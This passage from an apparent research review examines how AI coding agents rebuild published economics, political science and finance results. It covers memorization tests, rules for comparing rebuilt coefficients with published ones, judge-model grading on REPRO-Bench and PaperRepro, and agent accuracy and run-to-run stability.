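All 48 papers in the Kohler sample appeared between 2020 and 2023, well before the models' training cutoffs, so the training data may include the articles, their code or both. Memorized code is probably the greater concern in a rebuild. If the breakfast paper doesn't mention clustering by classroom, but the model has memorized the original script, it may cluster that way anyway and match the published standard error. The paper's description would then seem complete when it isn't.

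Kohler and colleagues argue that an agent would find it hard to use what it remembers, because it has to turn that into working Python, and none of the original packages is mainly in Python. This makes it unlikely that agents recite whole programs. But an agent could still use a single remembered detail, such as the right clustering variable, in any language.

The usual test for remembered results compares how well agents reproduce papers from before and after the model's training data cutoff. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex reproduce ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five from before August 2025 and five from after. The agents did slightly better on the newer papers, but the difference was not significant.

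With five papers in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. If grades typically vary by about one point from paper to paper, the two groups would have to differ by roughly one and a half points on the five-point scale. Economists also often circulate working papers years before publication, so a model may have read an early version of a paper that counts as new. The final package, however, usually becomes public only with the article, so the models are less likely to have seen the code.

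Alizadeh and colleagues made the same comparison for reruns. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right for papers from before its cutoff and 96.2% for later ones. For Codex, the figures were 62.9% and 62.5%. They found a similar pattern when they used preprint dates. But only eight of the 54 papers are later than Claude Code's cutoff, which they put at April 2025. With about four tasks per paper, one more wrong answer would lower the 96.2% by around three points.

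The two models' cutoff dates are uncertain. Alizadeh and colleagues give April 2025 for one and May 2024 for the other, while Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 for both. If August 2025 is right, only six of the 54 papers are new to either model, and some papers in the "after" groups belong in the "before" groups. This would make any effect of memory harder to see.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the agents could identify the papers from the anonymised packages.

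| Correctly identified, out of 54 papers | Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Title | 18.5% |
| Authors | 20.4% |
| Journal | 27.8% |
| Year | 48.1% |
| All four | 11.1% |

Claude Code fully identified six papers, and Codex identified none. Claude Code's prompt, unlike Codex's, told it to search the files for clues before guessing, so its six successes may partly reflect clues left in the packages. Codex answered "unknown" for the authors, journal and year of 92.6% of the papers, so its result may partly reflect a reluctance to guess. The test suggests that agents seldom recognise a paper from its data and code alone. But an agent can remember part of an analysis without knowing which paper it comes from, or identify a paper without remembering any of its results.

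These results provide little evidence about a system that reveals the title, as the Kohler system does in its task file. Another test suggests that seeing titles and authors affects accuracy. Alizadeh and colleagues ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, the older benchmark of reruns. With titles and authors visible, both agents got all 54 tasks right. When the researchers removed this information, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

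They conclude that the original scores partly reflect answers the agents looked up or inferred from the names. For Codex, another plausible explanation is that anonymising the files broke some scripts or removed useful information about the setup, since its rate of failed runs rose from zero to 16.7%. Claude Code's failure rate rose by only 1.2 percentage points, and nearly all of its drop in score came from wrong answers. Broken files are a less likely cause of that drop, but it amounts to about six tasks per run.

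Salunkhe and colleagues don't rule out memory either. All their agents are newer than the papers they reproduce, and if an agent fixes a problem with code it remembers, the auditor still counts the run as a success.

A more direct test would be to give the model a paper's title and blinded table template, but no data, and ask it to fill in the numbers. If its guesses were closer to the published values for old papers than for new ones, it would have to be remembering something. The test needs no code and is cheap, so it could cover hundreds of papers instead of ten.

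When a paper's original code works, a researcher can run an even better test by removing a random tenth of the rows from the data before the agent starts and running the original code on the rest. The correct coefficient might then be 1.43 instead of 1.50. An agent that does the analysis will report 1.43, and one that copies or remembers the published result will report 1.50. The new answers exist nowhere else, so the test works even for famous papers. It can't detect remembered code, because that code would give the right answer on the altered data too. The only protection against that is to use papers whose code became public after the model's training ended.

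## Comparing rebuilt tables with published ones

After the checks for copying, someone has to decide how well the agent's numbers match the published ones. If the breakfast paper reports a coefficient of 1.50 and the agent gets 1.47, most readers would call that close, but a program needs an exact rule. The same rebuilt table gets a B under one of the two reasonable rules described below and fails completely under the other.

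### Lining up cells, units and digits

Kohler and colleagues' comparison program first pairs each cell in the agent's table with the published cell in the same position. The shared template makes this easy, but any such program still has to treat "4,650" and "4650.0" as the same number and not read "(0.75)" as negative. It should also pair cells only by position. If it searched the agent's table for the nearest number instead, an agent that had swapped the results for two experimental groups would get full marks.

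The program then looks for values that are off by roughly a power of ten, which usually means the agent used different units. In the breakfast study, the coefficient on household income is 0.30 per thousand dollars. An agent that leaves income in dollars gets 0.0003, which is the same finding, and multiplying by 1,000 restores the match.

This power-of-ten correction misses some unit errors, including the ones behind most of the very large differences in Kohler and colleagues' results. It also can't fix a mix-up between monthly and yearly income, which differ by a factor of 12. And it can count a wrong result as a match, because an agent that reports 0.15 instead of 1.50 may have run a different regression that happens to give a tenth of the published value. A safer rule would rescale a coefficient only if its standard error is off by the same factor, and would record every change.

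Finally, the program rounds the agent's number to as many decimal places as the paper prints, so 1.4963 matches a printed 1.50. The program has to correct the units before rounding, because 0.0003 rounded to two decimals is 0.00, and multiplying that can't recover the original number. Rounding also makes small numbers hard to compare. If a paper prints 0.01, the unrounded value could be 0.0149. If the agent gets 0.0151, the program rounds it to 0.02, which looks like an error of 100%.

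### Three measures of a difference

Kohler and colleagues calculate three measures for regression coefficients. In the formulas below, *b* is the published coefficient, *s* is its published standard error and *r* is the rebuilt coefficient.

| Measure | Definition | 1.50 (0.75) rebuilt as 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | *r* and *b* are both positive or both negative | Yes |
| Percentage difference | 100 × \|*r* − *b*\| / \|*b*\| | 10% |
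| Difference in standard errors | \|*r* − *b*\| / *s* | 0.2 |

Sign agreement shows whether the rebuilt effect points in the same direction as the published one. It doesn't measure size, so a rebuilt coefficient of 0.01 counts as agreeing with a published 1.50. It's also easy to score well, because an agent that always guessed "positive" would be right for 68% of the coefficients in the Kohler sample. A wrong sign can also have a trivial cause. If the agent codes the breakfast variable as 1 for schools without free breakfasts, it gets −1.50 instead of 1.50, and changing one line of code fixes it.

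The percentage difference takes size into account, but it can become huge when the published value is close to zero. One large error can also dominate an average. If an agent gets nine coefficients exactly right and reports the tenth in cents instead of dollars, that coefficient is off by 9,900% and the average error is 990%. When Kohler and colleagues average percentage differences, they leave out values above 300% and report how many there were. The percentage difference also doesn't account for how precisely the original study measured the effect.

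Measuring the difference between coefficients in standard errors takes precision into account. Kohler and colleagues use 1.96 standard errors as their threshold because a 95% confidence interval extends that far on either side of the published coefficient. For the breakfast coefficient of 1.50, the interval runs from 0.03 to 2.97.

Even if a rebuilt coefficient falls inside this interval, a gap of half a standard error from the published one means that something in the analysis was different. Both estimates use the same data, so if the agent had run the same regression, the gap would be zero apart from rounding. The measure only describes the size of the gap and can't show that the two coefficients are "not significantly different". That phrase belongs to a significance test of estimates from separate samples, which checks whether chance differences between the samples could explain the gap.

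A proper test would need the standard error of the gap itself, which is often much smaller than the published one. If both estimates have a standard error of *s*, and their correlation across repeated samples would be ρ, the standard error of the gap is:

***s* × √(2 × (1 − ρ))**

Estimates from two versions of a regression that share nearly all their observations and controls might have a correlation of 0.98. If both have a standard error of *s*, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.2*s*. A gap of 0.6 published standard errors is then three times its own standard error, even though it looks small when measured against the published one.

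Measuring differences in standard errors can also let large discrepancies pass when the original study is imprecise. If the agent gets 0.10 instead of 1.50 for the breakfast coefficient, the difference is 1.87 standard errors, which is within the threshold even though the effect has almost disappeared. The measure also can't be applied to about one coefficient in six, because the 48 papers contain 5,149 coefficients but only 4,253 standard errors.

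None of the three measures shows whether a result is still statistically significant. Comparing the significance stars as well would help readers who want to know whether the paper's conclusion still holds.

### From differences to letter grades

Kohler and colleagues combine the sign and the percentage difference into a letter grade for each cell. They use a separate scale for published values between −0.001 and 0.001, where percentage differences are unstable.

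| Grade | Points | Most published values | Published values near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Less than 2% off | Less than 0.002 off |
| B | 4 | 2% to under 20% off | 0.002 to under 0.02 off |
| C | 3 | 20% to under 40% off | 0.02 to under 0.05 off |
| D | 2 | 40% to under 60% off | 0.05 to under 0.1 off |
| E | 1 | 60% or more off, or wrong sign | 0.1 or more off, or wrong sign |
| F | 0 | Missing | Missing |

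Grades limit the influence of extreme values. A coefficient that is off by 9,900% gets an E, the same grade as one that is off by 70%, so one mistake in units can't dominate the average.

But the bands are wide enough to hide a loss of statistical significance. If the agent gets 1.22 for the breakfast coefficient, the estimate is 19% too low and earns a B. With the same standard error of 0.75, the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error falls from 2.0 to 1.63, and both stars disappear.

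Here is how the rules work for a table with five invented cells:

| Published | Standard error | Rebuilt | Percentage difference | Difference in standard errors | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 25% | 0.6 | C |
| 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.03 | 1.5% | 3.0 | A |
| 0.012 | 0.040 | −0.010 | 183% | 0.55 | E |
| 0.0005 | Not given | 0.0020 | 300% | – | A |
| 0.300 | 0.100 | Missing | – | – | F |

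The grade and the difference measured in standard errors often disagree. The coefficient of 2.00 gets an A because the rebuilt value, 2.03, is only 1.5% higher. But the original study measured this effect so precisely that 2.03 is well outside its confidence interval. The agent probably did something slightly different, such as keeping a few records that the authors dropped. This won't matter to most readers, but it is worth investigating for anyone looking for errors in the description of the method.

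The coefficient of 0.012 shows the opposite problem. Its standard error is more than three times as large, so the paper found no clear effect. The rebuilt coefficient of −0.010 leads to the same conclusion, but the cell still gets an E because the sign changed.

The published value of 0.0005 gets an A only because of its units. The rebuilt value is four times as large, but the absolute difference is 0.0015, which is below the limit of 0.002. Suppose this is the effect of one extra dollar of income. If the table gave the effect of a thousand dollars instead, the published value would be 0.5 and the rebuilt one 2.0, and the same mistake would get an E.

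P-values near the boundary between the two scales get inconsistent grades. A published p-value of 0.0009 that is reproduced as 0.0020 gets an A, but a published 0.0010 that is reproduced as 0.0020 gets an E because it has doubled. All of these p-values would get three stars. It would make more sense to grade p-values by their absolute difference throughout, or by whether they fall on the same side of the usual significance cut-offs.

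### What averaging hides

Kohler and colleagues grade a table by averaging the points of its cells and converting the average back into a letter. An average of at least 4.5 is an A, at least 3.5 a B, at least 2.5 a C and at least 1.5 a D. Anything lower is an E, except that a table with every cell missing gets an F.

The main results leave out missing cells. In the five-cell table, the other four grades are worth 3, 5, 1 and 5 points, and their average of 3.5 is just enough for a B. If the missing cell counts as zero, the average falls to 2.8 and the table gets a C.

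Leaving out missing cells rewards an agent for skipping whatever it finds difficult, whereas counting them as zero penalizes it for cells that no agent could fill because the package lacks the data. Kohler and colleagues therefore also report a compromise, in which a missing cell counts against an agent only if at least one other agent filled it. This is probably the fairest of the three, although an agent that makes up a number for an impossible cell would lower the other agents' grades. The choice can change the ranking, since a different combination of model and scaffold ranks first at the level of whole papers when the researchers include missing cells and tables.

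Every cell in a table counts equally, whether it holds the paper's main finding or the number of observations. Suppose an agent gets seven of the eight results in the breakfast table exactly right but reports −1.50 for the breakfast coefficient in column (2). The table's average score is (7 × 5 + 1) / 8 = 4.5, so it gets an A even though the main result has the wrong sign.

A paper's grade is the average of its table grades, calculated in the same way but excluding tables that got an F. A small table therefore counts as much as a large one, and a table of descriptive statistics counts as much as the main results. Rounding errors can also add up, because the letters are converted back into points before the second average. If a paper has two tables with averages of 4.5 and 3.5, they become an A and a B, worth 5 and 4 points. The paper then averages 4.5 and gets an A, although the average of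 the unrounded table scores is 4.0, which is a B.

These grades are useful for comparing agents across thousands of cells. Someone checking a single paper would learn more from the share of missing cells and a short list of the coefficients behind the paper's main claims, with the published and rebuilt values side by side.

### Exact matching after a rerun

Xu and Yang, whose system reruns the original authors' code, use a much stricter rule. They round each coefficient from the code to the number of decimals in the paper and accept it only if it then equals the published one. If the published coefficient is 0.120, a result of 0.1204 matches and 0.1206 doesn't.

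By this rule, none of the five cells in the example above matches. Xu and Yang give a paper their lowest verdict, "not reproducible", if fewer than half of its coefficients match, so a paper with only this table would get that verdict. Kohler and colleagues' main method gives the same table a B.

Requiring exact matches makes sense for a rerun, because the same code and data should normally give the same numbers. A rebuild in another language may legitimately differ in a few places, such as bootstrapped standard errors. But ordinary regression coefficients don't depend on the software in this way. The share of exact matches is therefore worth reporting for rebuilds too, because it's the only one of these measures that shows whether an agent repeated the analysis or only came close.

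Xu and Yang compare only coefficients because papers report standard errors inconsistently, and some standard errors depend on random draws. They argue that an exact match implies the controls, fixed effects, sample and data transformations are all correct. That's usually a fair inference when the paper prints several digits. But matching coefficients can't verify the clustering, which changes the standard errors and can determine whether a result is significant.

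Their system also has to find the right number in its log of every regression in the package, with no template to show which result belongs in which cell. A program looks for the best overall pairing of printed and logged coefficients, using each logged coefficient only once. If a paper prints 0.05 in three places, the log must contain three coefficients that round to 0.05.

With a long log, a printed coefficient can find a match by accident. Suppose the code doesn't produce the published number, but the log contains 200 unrelated coefficients spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The chance that at least one of them rounds to the published value depends on how many decimals the paper prints:

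| Decimals printed | Chance of an accidental match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 2% |

The one-to-one rule does little to prevent accidental matches here, because most of the 200 coefficients are still available to match. Real coefficients also tend to bunch near zero, so small values are more likely to match by accident.

Chance can't plausibly explain why dozens of coefficients in a paper all match. But one or two wrong coefficients could match by chance in a paper that otherwise reproduces, and a contradiction between the code and the article often affects only that many. Xu and Yang don't report how often this happens, but in the vote-buying study, the four coefficients that depend on the missing survey file remained unmatched.

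Two additions would reduce the uncertainty. The program could require all the coefficients in a table column to come from the same logged regression, with the same number of observations as the paper reports. The log already records sample sizes, so this needs no new runs. Researchers could also match each paper's coefficients against the log of an unrelated paper. Any matches would be accidental, so their frequency would directly estimate the error rate.

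Some projects need only a pass or a fail from the comparison before they go on to other work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) have agents test how published findings hold up under many alternative analyses. These analyses start only after an agent has reproduced the published paper's headline coefficients to within 15%. The headline coefficients are normally those in the first column of the main table, and a person reviews that choice beforehand.

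A 15% limit is generous. It would let the breakfast coefficient fall to 1.28, enough to lose one of its two stars. Gao and Xiao didn't need the leeway. Across ten papers from a management journal, nearly all the estimates matched their targets to the printed digits, and the largest difference they list as a percentage is 0.04%. But the agents could read the original code, and for three papers the target was the output of that code on the deposited data instead of the published table. An agent working only from a paper's description would have a harder time meeting the same limit.

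### Fixed rules and judge models

Many systems grade the output with a language model, called a judge model, instead of a fixed rule. Kohler and colleagues list ten earlier systems for reproducing or replicating research. Six use only a judge model, three use only fixed rules, and one uses both.

A judge can consider things that a numerical comparison can't, such as whether the code makes sense. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this broader kind of judgement on 112 social science papers that people have already tried to reproduce. An agent receives the article, the reproduction package and a list of major findings. It must run and inspect the code, then score the paper from 1 to 4. The researchers compare this score with one based on the human reproduction report.

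| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The major findings can't be reproduced | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
| 3 | The analysis is right, but the paper has minor reporting errors | 8 |
| 4 | The major findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

One paper with a score of 3 reports 3.9 where the calculation gives 3.848. The authors seem to have rounded first to 3.85 and then to 3.9, although the correct figure to one decimal is 3.8. Xu and Yang's rule would treat this as a mismatch, and Kohler and colleagues' rules would give it a B. Neither approach could identify double rounding as the cause from the numbers alone.

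A fixed rule is even less likely to assign a score of 2 correctly. In one paper with this score, the code handles missing values for gender inconsistently, but the findings don't change. If every number matches, a person or model can find the problem only by reading the code.

In the original study, the best of three existing agents gave the right score for only 21.4% of the papers, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Always answering 4 would have been right 42.9% of the time. Much of the problem was that this agent produced a valid score for only 46.4% of the papers. Hu and colleagues then built an improved version that records a provisional score before it starts work. It reached the 36.6% mentioned earlier, but a provisional score can hide that the agent never managed to run the code.

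The agents also made mistakes in the comparison. One wrote a faulty script to compare its results with the paper's and concluded that matching numbers didn't match. This is a good reason to write and test the comparison program once, instead of letting the agent write a new one for each paper.

### Separating the agent that runs from the agent that scores

*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides the same task among several agents. One sets up the software and plans the order of the scripts, a second runs them and saves the results as files, and a third compares these files with the tables and figures in the article and gives the score. The system got 44.6% of the REPRO-Bench papers right.

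The 44.6% accuracy is only slightly better than always answering 4, and the comparison with earlier agents is somewhat unfair. Zhang and colleagues ran each paper twice and counted it as correct if either run gave the right score. Hu and colleagues don't mention giving their agents a second run. A user who doesn't already know the right score can't pick the better of two runs, so they would get the accuracy of a single run, which is probably lower than 44.6%.

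The system was right for 85% of the papers with a true score of 1 and 56% of those with a 4, but only 14% of those with a 2 and 11% of those with a 3. A judge would add the most to a numerical comparison on papers with a 2 or 3, because their main findings still hold and the problem lies in the code or the reporting.

Even the 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because the system gave far too many papers a score of 1, meaning irreproducible. It gave that score to 32 papers whose findings do reproduce and about 17 whose findings don't, so the score was wrong about two times in three. In most of the 32 cases, the system had failed to install the software, had run the wrong scripts or had run them in the wrong order. A grading system should report "could not run" separately, since the cause is often the agent rather than the paper.

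Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered, using a random subset of 30 papers.

| Version | Correct scores | Reproducible papers not scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% | 70.8% |
| One agent sets up and runs the code | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| One agent runs the code and scores the paper | 30.0% | 45.8% |
| Scoring agent can't extract single tables and figures | 40.0% | 66.7% |
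| Scoring agent can't view images directly | 26.7% | 45.8% |

When one agent both ran the code and scored the paper, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 30.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that long logs from running the code interfere with the evaluation. This fits the results better than the possibility that the agent judged its own work too leniently, which should have led it to call more papers reproducible. The last column shows that it called fewer.

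The difference is four papers out of 30, so it could be partly luck. In another test on 30 papers, the full system scored 46.7%, which is one more paper than in this table. Separating the two jobs still makes sense because it takes little extra effort and leaves files that a person can check.

The largest drop came when the scoring agent couldn't view the tables and figures directly and had to query another model about them. Kohler and colleagues' structured tables avoid this problem, but figures still need a judge that can view them. In a case study of a figure from *Nature*, Zhang and colleagues cut the number of model iterations from 500 to 2 to save time, and the result still looked almost identical to the original. A judge that only compares the two images would miss such a change.

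All of these REPRO-Bench results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer agents are much better at running other people's code, so they should make far fewer of the mistakes that produced the false scores of 1. It's less clear how much better they are at assigning the middle scores, which depend on noticing small flaws in code that works.

Some of the benchmark's answers are also flawed. Zhang and colleagues found problems in 13 of the 112 papers, including some labelled reproducible although the package lacked necessary data. After they corrected these problems, their system's accuracy rose to 50.9%, compared with 45.5% for always answering 4.

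A fixed rule should compare the numbers in a rebuilt table with the published ones, because it gives the same result every time and anyone can check the arithmetic. A judge model is better used to read the code for problems that don't change the numbers, and it should cite the lines it flags so that a person can check them.

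## How well agents have rebuilt published results

The best agent that Kohler and colleagues tested got the right sign for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and more than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. The strongest agents matched the printed digits exactly for only a little over 40% of their coefficients. These figures leave out the cells that the agents didn't fill, and they come from papers that people had already reproduced in full.

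### From 109 papers to 48

The sample starts with 109 papers that the Institute for Replication had checked. Its teams had reproduced 59 of them perfectly, a strict standard that some of the other 50 may have narrowly missed. The final sample is the 48 perfectly reproduced papers that had both usable data and tables the system could extract. Of these, 29 are from economics journals and 19 are from political science journals.

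This selection makes the test fair to the agents, but it makes the results a poor guide to how they would do on a paper picked at random, because authors whose packages work perfectly probably also describe their methods more carefully than most. No agent earned an A or a B on more than 63% of the selected papers. That is about 30 papers, just over a quarter of the original 109.

The sample also has no papers with numbers known to be wrong, so the study measures how often agents match correct results but not how well they would detect incorrect ones.

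### How much the agents filled in

Seven pairings of four models and four scaffolds each attempted all 48 papers. GLM-5 is the only open-weight model of the four, meaning anyone can download and run it.

| Scaffold and model | Tables | Cells | Coefficients | Standard errors | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 95% | 90% | 88% | 90% | 71% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 95% | 81% | 77% | 73% | 70% |
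| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 91% | 85% | 84% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 88% | 86% | 86% | 84% | 67% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 86% | 66% | 67% | 55% | 54% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 93% | 76% | 79% | 57% | 59% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5 | 95% | 77% | 84% | 64% | 53% |

A table cell counts as filled if it contains a usable number, right or wrong. Claude Code left the fewest cells empty and was the only pairing with at least one usable table for every paper. The two pairings with mini-SWE-agent often reported a coefficient without its standard error, so a reader couldn't tell whether the rebuilt result was statistically significant.

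The percentages in the middle columns are based only on the cells that the study assessed for each pairing, which ranged from about 9,700 to 12,100. The last column divides the filled cells by all 14,102 extracted cells, excluding confidence intervals. By that measure, mini-SWE-agent with GLM-5 drops from fifth place to last. The measure is somewhat harsh, because extraction problems account for some of the unassessed cells, but it shows that small differences in completion between pairings don't mean much.

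### How close the numbers were

OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had the highest sign agreement, at 91%, and mini-SWE-agent with the same model had the lowest, at 75%. The top three pairings of agent and model all reached at least 85%. Since 68% of the published coefficients are positive, the weakest pairing did only slightly better than an agent that always guesses "positive".

Every pairing of agent and model had more than half of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had the smallest average percentage error for coefficients, standard errors, p-values and R-squared. Claude Code and the two Codex pairings came next and did about equally well.

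The results look worse by letter grade, because a table needs most of its cells to be right to earn a high grade. Across the seven pairings, the highest share of tables with an A was about a quarter, and the highest share with an A or a B was 60%. For whole papers, those figures were about a fifth and 63%. The best pairing earned an A on twice as many tables as the worst.

These results are noticeably lower if empty cells count as errors. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 filled 86% of the coefficients and got 91% of those signs right, so it got the sign right for about 78% of all the coefficients. For mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4, the figure falls from 75% to about 59%. For OpenCode with GLM-5, it is at most about 61%, because the agent filled only 67% of the coefficients. The last two figures are below the 68% for always guessing "positive". An empty cell is more useful to a reader than a guess, but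 the original figures depend on which cells the agents skipped.

How blank tables are scored can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose that, on a paper with five tables, one agent gets four As and leaves the fifth table blank, while another gets three As and two Bs. The first agent averages 5.0 if blank tables are excluded or 4.0 if they count as zero, and the second averages 4.6 either way.

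In the study, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 loses its lead at the level of whole papers once missing results are counted. Claude Code most likely takes the lead instead, since it had the fewest missing results. In a related analysis that counts missing results as zero, the average run scored 2.54 out of 5, just enough for a C.

OpenCode with GPT-5.4 is therefore the better choice if a wrong number would do more harm than a blank one. Claude Code's more complete output may be more useful for a first pass over many tables.

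### What goes with a better result

The comparison between scaffolds comes closest to showing cause and effect, because the researchers chose the scaffold and gave each one the same papers. GPT-5.4 did much better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, by 0.57 grade points in a regression that holds fixed the paper and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). GLM-5 scored 0.34 points lower in OpenCode. A good result with one model therefore doesn't show that the scaffold suits another.

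Holding tokens fixed may also hide part of a scaffold's effect. If OpenCode helps GPT-5.4 partly by letting it work longer, the extra tokens are part of that effect. This pairing used the most tokens, took the longest and made more than twice as many tool calls as the others, with many of the extra calls used to read files. It was also the most expensive of the pairings with recorded costs (Codex ran on a subscription that didn't report any).

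Among runs on the same paper, using twice as many tokens was associated with a grade 0.17 points higher. Much of this association reflects differences between agents. When the researchers also accounted for the pairing, it fell to 0.10 points and was only marginally significant (p = 0.099). Even if the 0.10 were entirely causal, an agent would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many tokens, to gain one full grade.

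Using more tokens may not cause higher grades. An agent that gives up early uses few tokens and gets a low grade, but forcing it to keep writing wouldn't necessarily improve the grade. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same papers with different token budgets or reasoning settings, as Kohler and colleagues suggest.

Agents reproduced descriptive statistics, such as averages and sample sizes, more accurately than regression results, which makes sense because an average requires fewer decisions than a regression. They did about equally well on main results, robustness checks and tables that explore why an effect occurs. Leaving out the descriptive tables barely changes how far the coefficients are from the published ones, so easy tables don't explain the agents' overall accuracy.

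Agents also did better on papers whose original code was in R than on those in Stata or MATLAB, and better on political science than on economics. These two comparisons largely overlap, because all 13 papers with R code come from political science journals and 24 of the 27 Stata papers come from economics journals. The Stata packages are also longer, averaging 8,042 lines compared with 1,881 for the R packages. The differences in performance could come from the language, the field or the complexity of the analysis, and 48 papers are too few to separate these effects.

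Larger datasets and longer agent-written programs were both associated with slightly lower grades (rank correlations of about −0.25). More tokens were associated with better results, but that comparison is between runs on the same paper, whereas the one for code length is across different papers. A complicated paper needs a longer program and is harder to reproduce, so asking an agent to write less code probably wouldn't improve its grade.

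### Running the same agent again

An agent can make different choices each time it runs, even with the same files. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Code and Codex with GPT-5.4 rebuild 20 randomly chosen papers two more times. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across all three runs.

Individual coefficients were much less stable. In 25% to 32% of cases, two runs of the same agent gave values for the same coefficient that were more than 1.96 published standard errors apart. For the breakfast coefficient of 1.50, which has a standard error of 0.75, a gap just over that threshold would mean getting 1.50 in one run and 0.02 in the next.

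Table grades hide much of the variation between runs. The average table has about 64 cells, so an improvement in one cell can offset a decline in another. The grades also limit the influence of large errors, so two runs can earn the same grade with very different numbers. The stability figure leaves out tables that got an F, so a table that appears in one run and is missing from the next doesn't count as unstable.

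The share of coefficients affected is probably higher than 25% to 32%, because those figures count pairs of runs. If an affected coefficient usually has two runs that agree and a third far from both, then two of its three pairs exceed the limit, and roughly 38% to 48% of coefficients would be affected.

A single run is therefore weak evidence about any particular number. An agent that gets 0.02 instead of 1.50 might well get 1.50 on its next attempt. Three runs seem a reasonable minimum for the few coefficients that a paper's main claims depend on, and reporting all three is better than picking the one closest to the paper's result.

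Disagreement between runs is useful because it can be measured without knowing the paper's result. If two runs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, at least one must be more than 0.98 standard errors from that result. Agreement is less informative, since an agent can misread the same sentence the same way every time.

Running a different agent is another way to check a result. Any two pairings gave a paper the same grade in only 33% to 55% of cases, and were within one grade in 68% to 87%. Pairings from the same developer tended to agree more, so a second agent from another company is probably a more independent check.

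### How people do without the code

No human researchers have rebuilt these 48 papers from the same summaries, so it's hard to know how good a 60% share of As and Bs is. A careful economist with only the summary and the data would also have to guess some details.

Miske and colleagues provide a rough comparison from human reproductions of 551 claims. They counted a claim as approximately reproducible if the new effect was within 15% of the original effect or the new p-value was within 0.05 of the original p-value. With each paper weighted equally, the 95% confidence interval for the share of claims that were at least approximately reproducible was 66.4% to 80.0%.

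This looks somewhat better than the agents' results, but the two tasks differ. People had the authors' code for some papers, which made their work easier. Their work was harder in another way, because the project started from a random sample of papers from 2009 to 2018, while the agents worked only on papers already known to reproduce. The 15% rule for a single claim is also a different test from an average over all the cells in a table.

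Access to the original materials also seems to help people reproduce results. A press release about the project, WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* (2026), reports that reproducibility was higher when more of the materials were accessible, but cautions that whether the relationship is causal still needs research. Authors who share their code may also be more careful with their analysis.

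The immigration study by Breznau and colleagues better isolates the effect of having the code, because every team worked on the same paper. The teams without the code did only somewhat worse than the others. But those teams knew the published results, and the agents didn't. Results from one paper also can't show how people would do on 48.

### Newer models on finance papers

Developers have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with stronger models. The most relevant test of newer models is by Gao and Xiao, who had agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 try to reproduce one main estimate from each of 324 finance and accounting papers. For most papers, the agents had to rebuild the dataset first.

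The agents reproduced 128 of the 305 main estimates (42%) that the original papers reported as positive or negative effects. A reproduced estimate had to have the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10, and a size within 25% of the original or, in linear models, within a tenth of a standard deviation of the outcome.

| Condition | Estimates that met it |
|---|---|
| Published sign | 245 of 305 (80%) |
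| Close to the published size | 190 of 305 (62%) |
| p-value of at most 0.10 | 168 of 305 (55%) |
| All three | 128 of 305 (42%) |

The p-value condition was the most common reason for failure. For 49 papers it was the only reason, so the agent found an effect of about the right size but measured it less precisely. Without that condition, the success rate would have been 58%. The size condition also allows some gaps larger than 25%. The median gap between the new and published estimates was 46% of the published value, so fewer than half of the new estimates can have been within 25%. The others that passed must have done so because the gap was small relative to the outcome's normal variation.

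The newer models usually had to collect the data as well as rebuild the tables, so the 42% doesn't mean they are worse at rebuilding tables. The agents reproduced 45% of the estimates when every input came from the authors' own files or the databases named in the paper, and 33% when they had to substitute another source for at least one input. But after accounting for which event each paper studied, the difference shrinks to about five percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

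The agents also had some advantages over those in the Kohler study. They could read the article, and if an estimate was more than 10% off the published number, another agent checked the data and code for mistakes. The reviewer wasn't allowed to search for a specification that came closer to that number. Reviews took place for 271 of the 324 papers, and in 201 of those cases the reviewer found an error or left the mismatch unresolved. Close matches on the first attempt were therefore uncommon even with these models.

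Muravyev's pipeline covered about four times as many finance articles, 1,328 in total. That count doesn't measure how often the pipeline succeeded, so it can't show whether the pipeline was more accurate.

### Rebuilds of machine-learning papers

Machine-learning papers often use public datasets, but an agent usually has to retrain the model, and the result depends on settings that the paper may not mention.

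Using GPT-4o, *REPA* replicated eight of ten text-classification papers, which its developers describe as a favourable, well-documented set. It replicated five with the smaller open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, but ten papers are too few to say how much of that gap comes from the model. The developers call their results a ceiling for language models as of mid-2026. That seems premature, because models far stronger than GPT-4o were available by then.

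Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, tried to improve the agent itself. They built 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and a small share of a graphics processor to reproduce the figure. Many of the original experiments were much larger than these limits allow, so the agent has to design a smaller version that tests the same claim.

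Their agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers trained Faraday on 242 of the tasks by having it attempt each one several times and rewarding the better attempts. This training accounts for the improvement, because without it the same model was the weakest agent they tested, even though it had the same tools and could also call on Codex.

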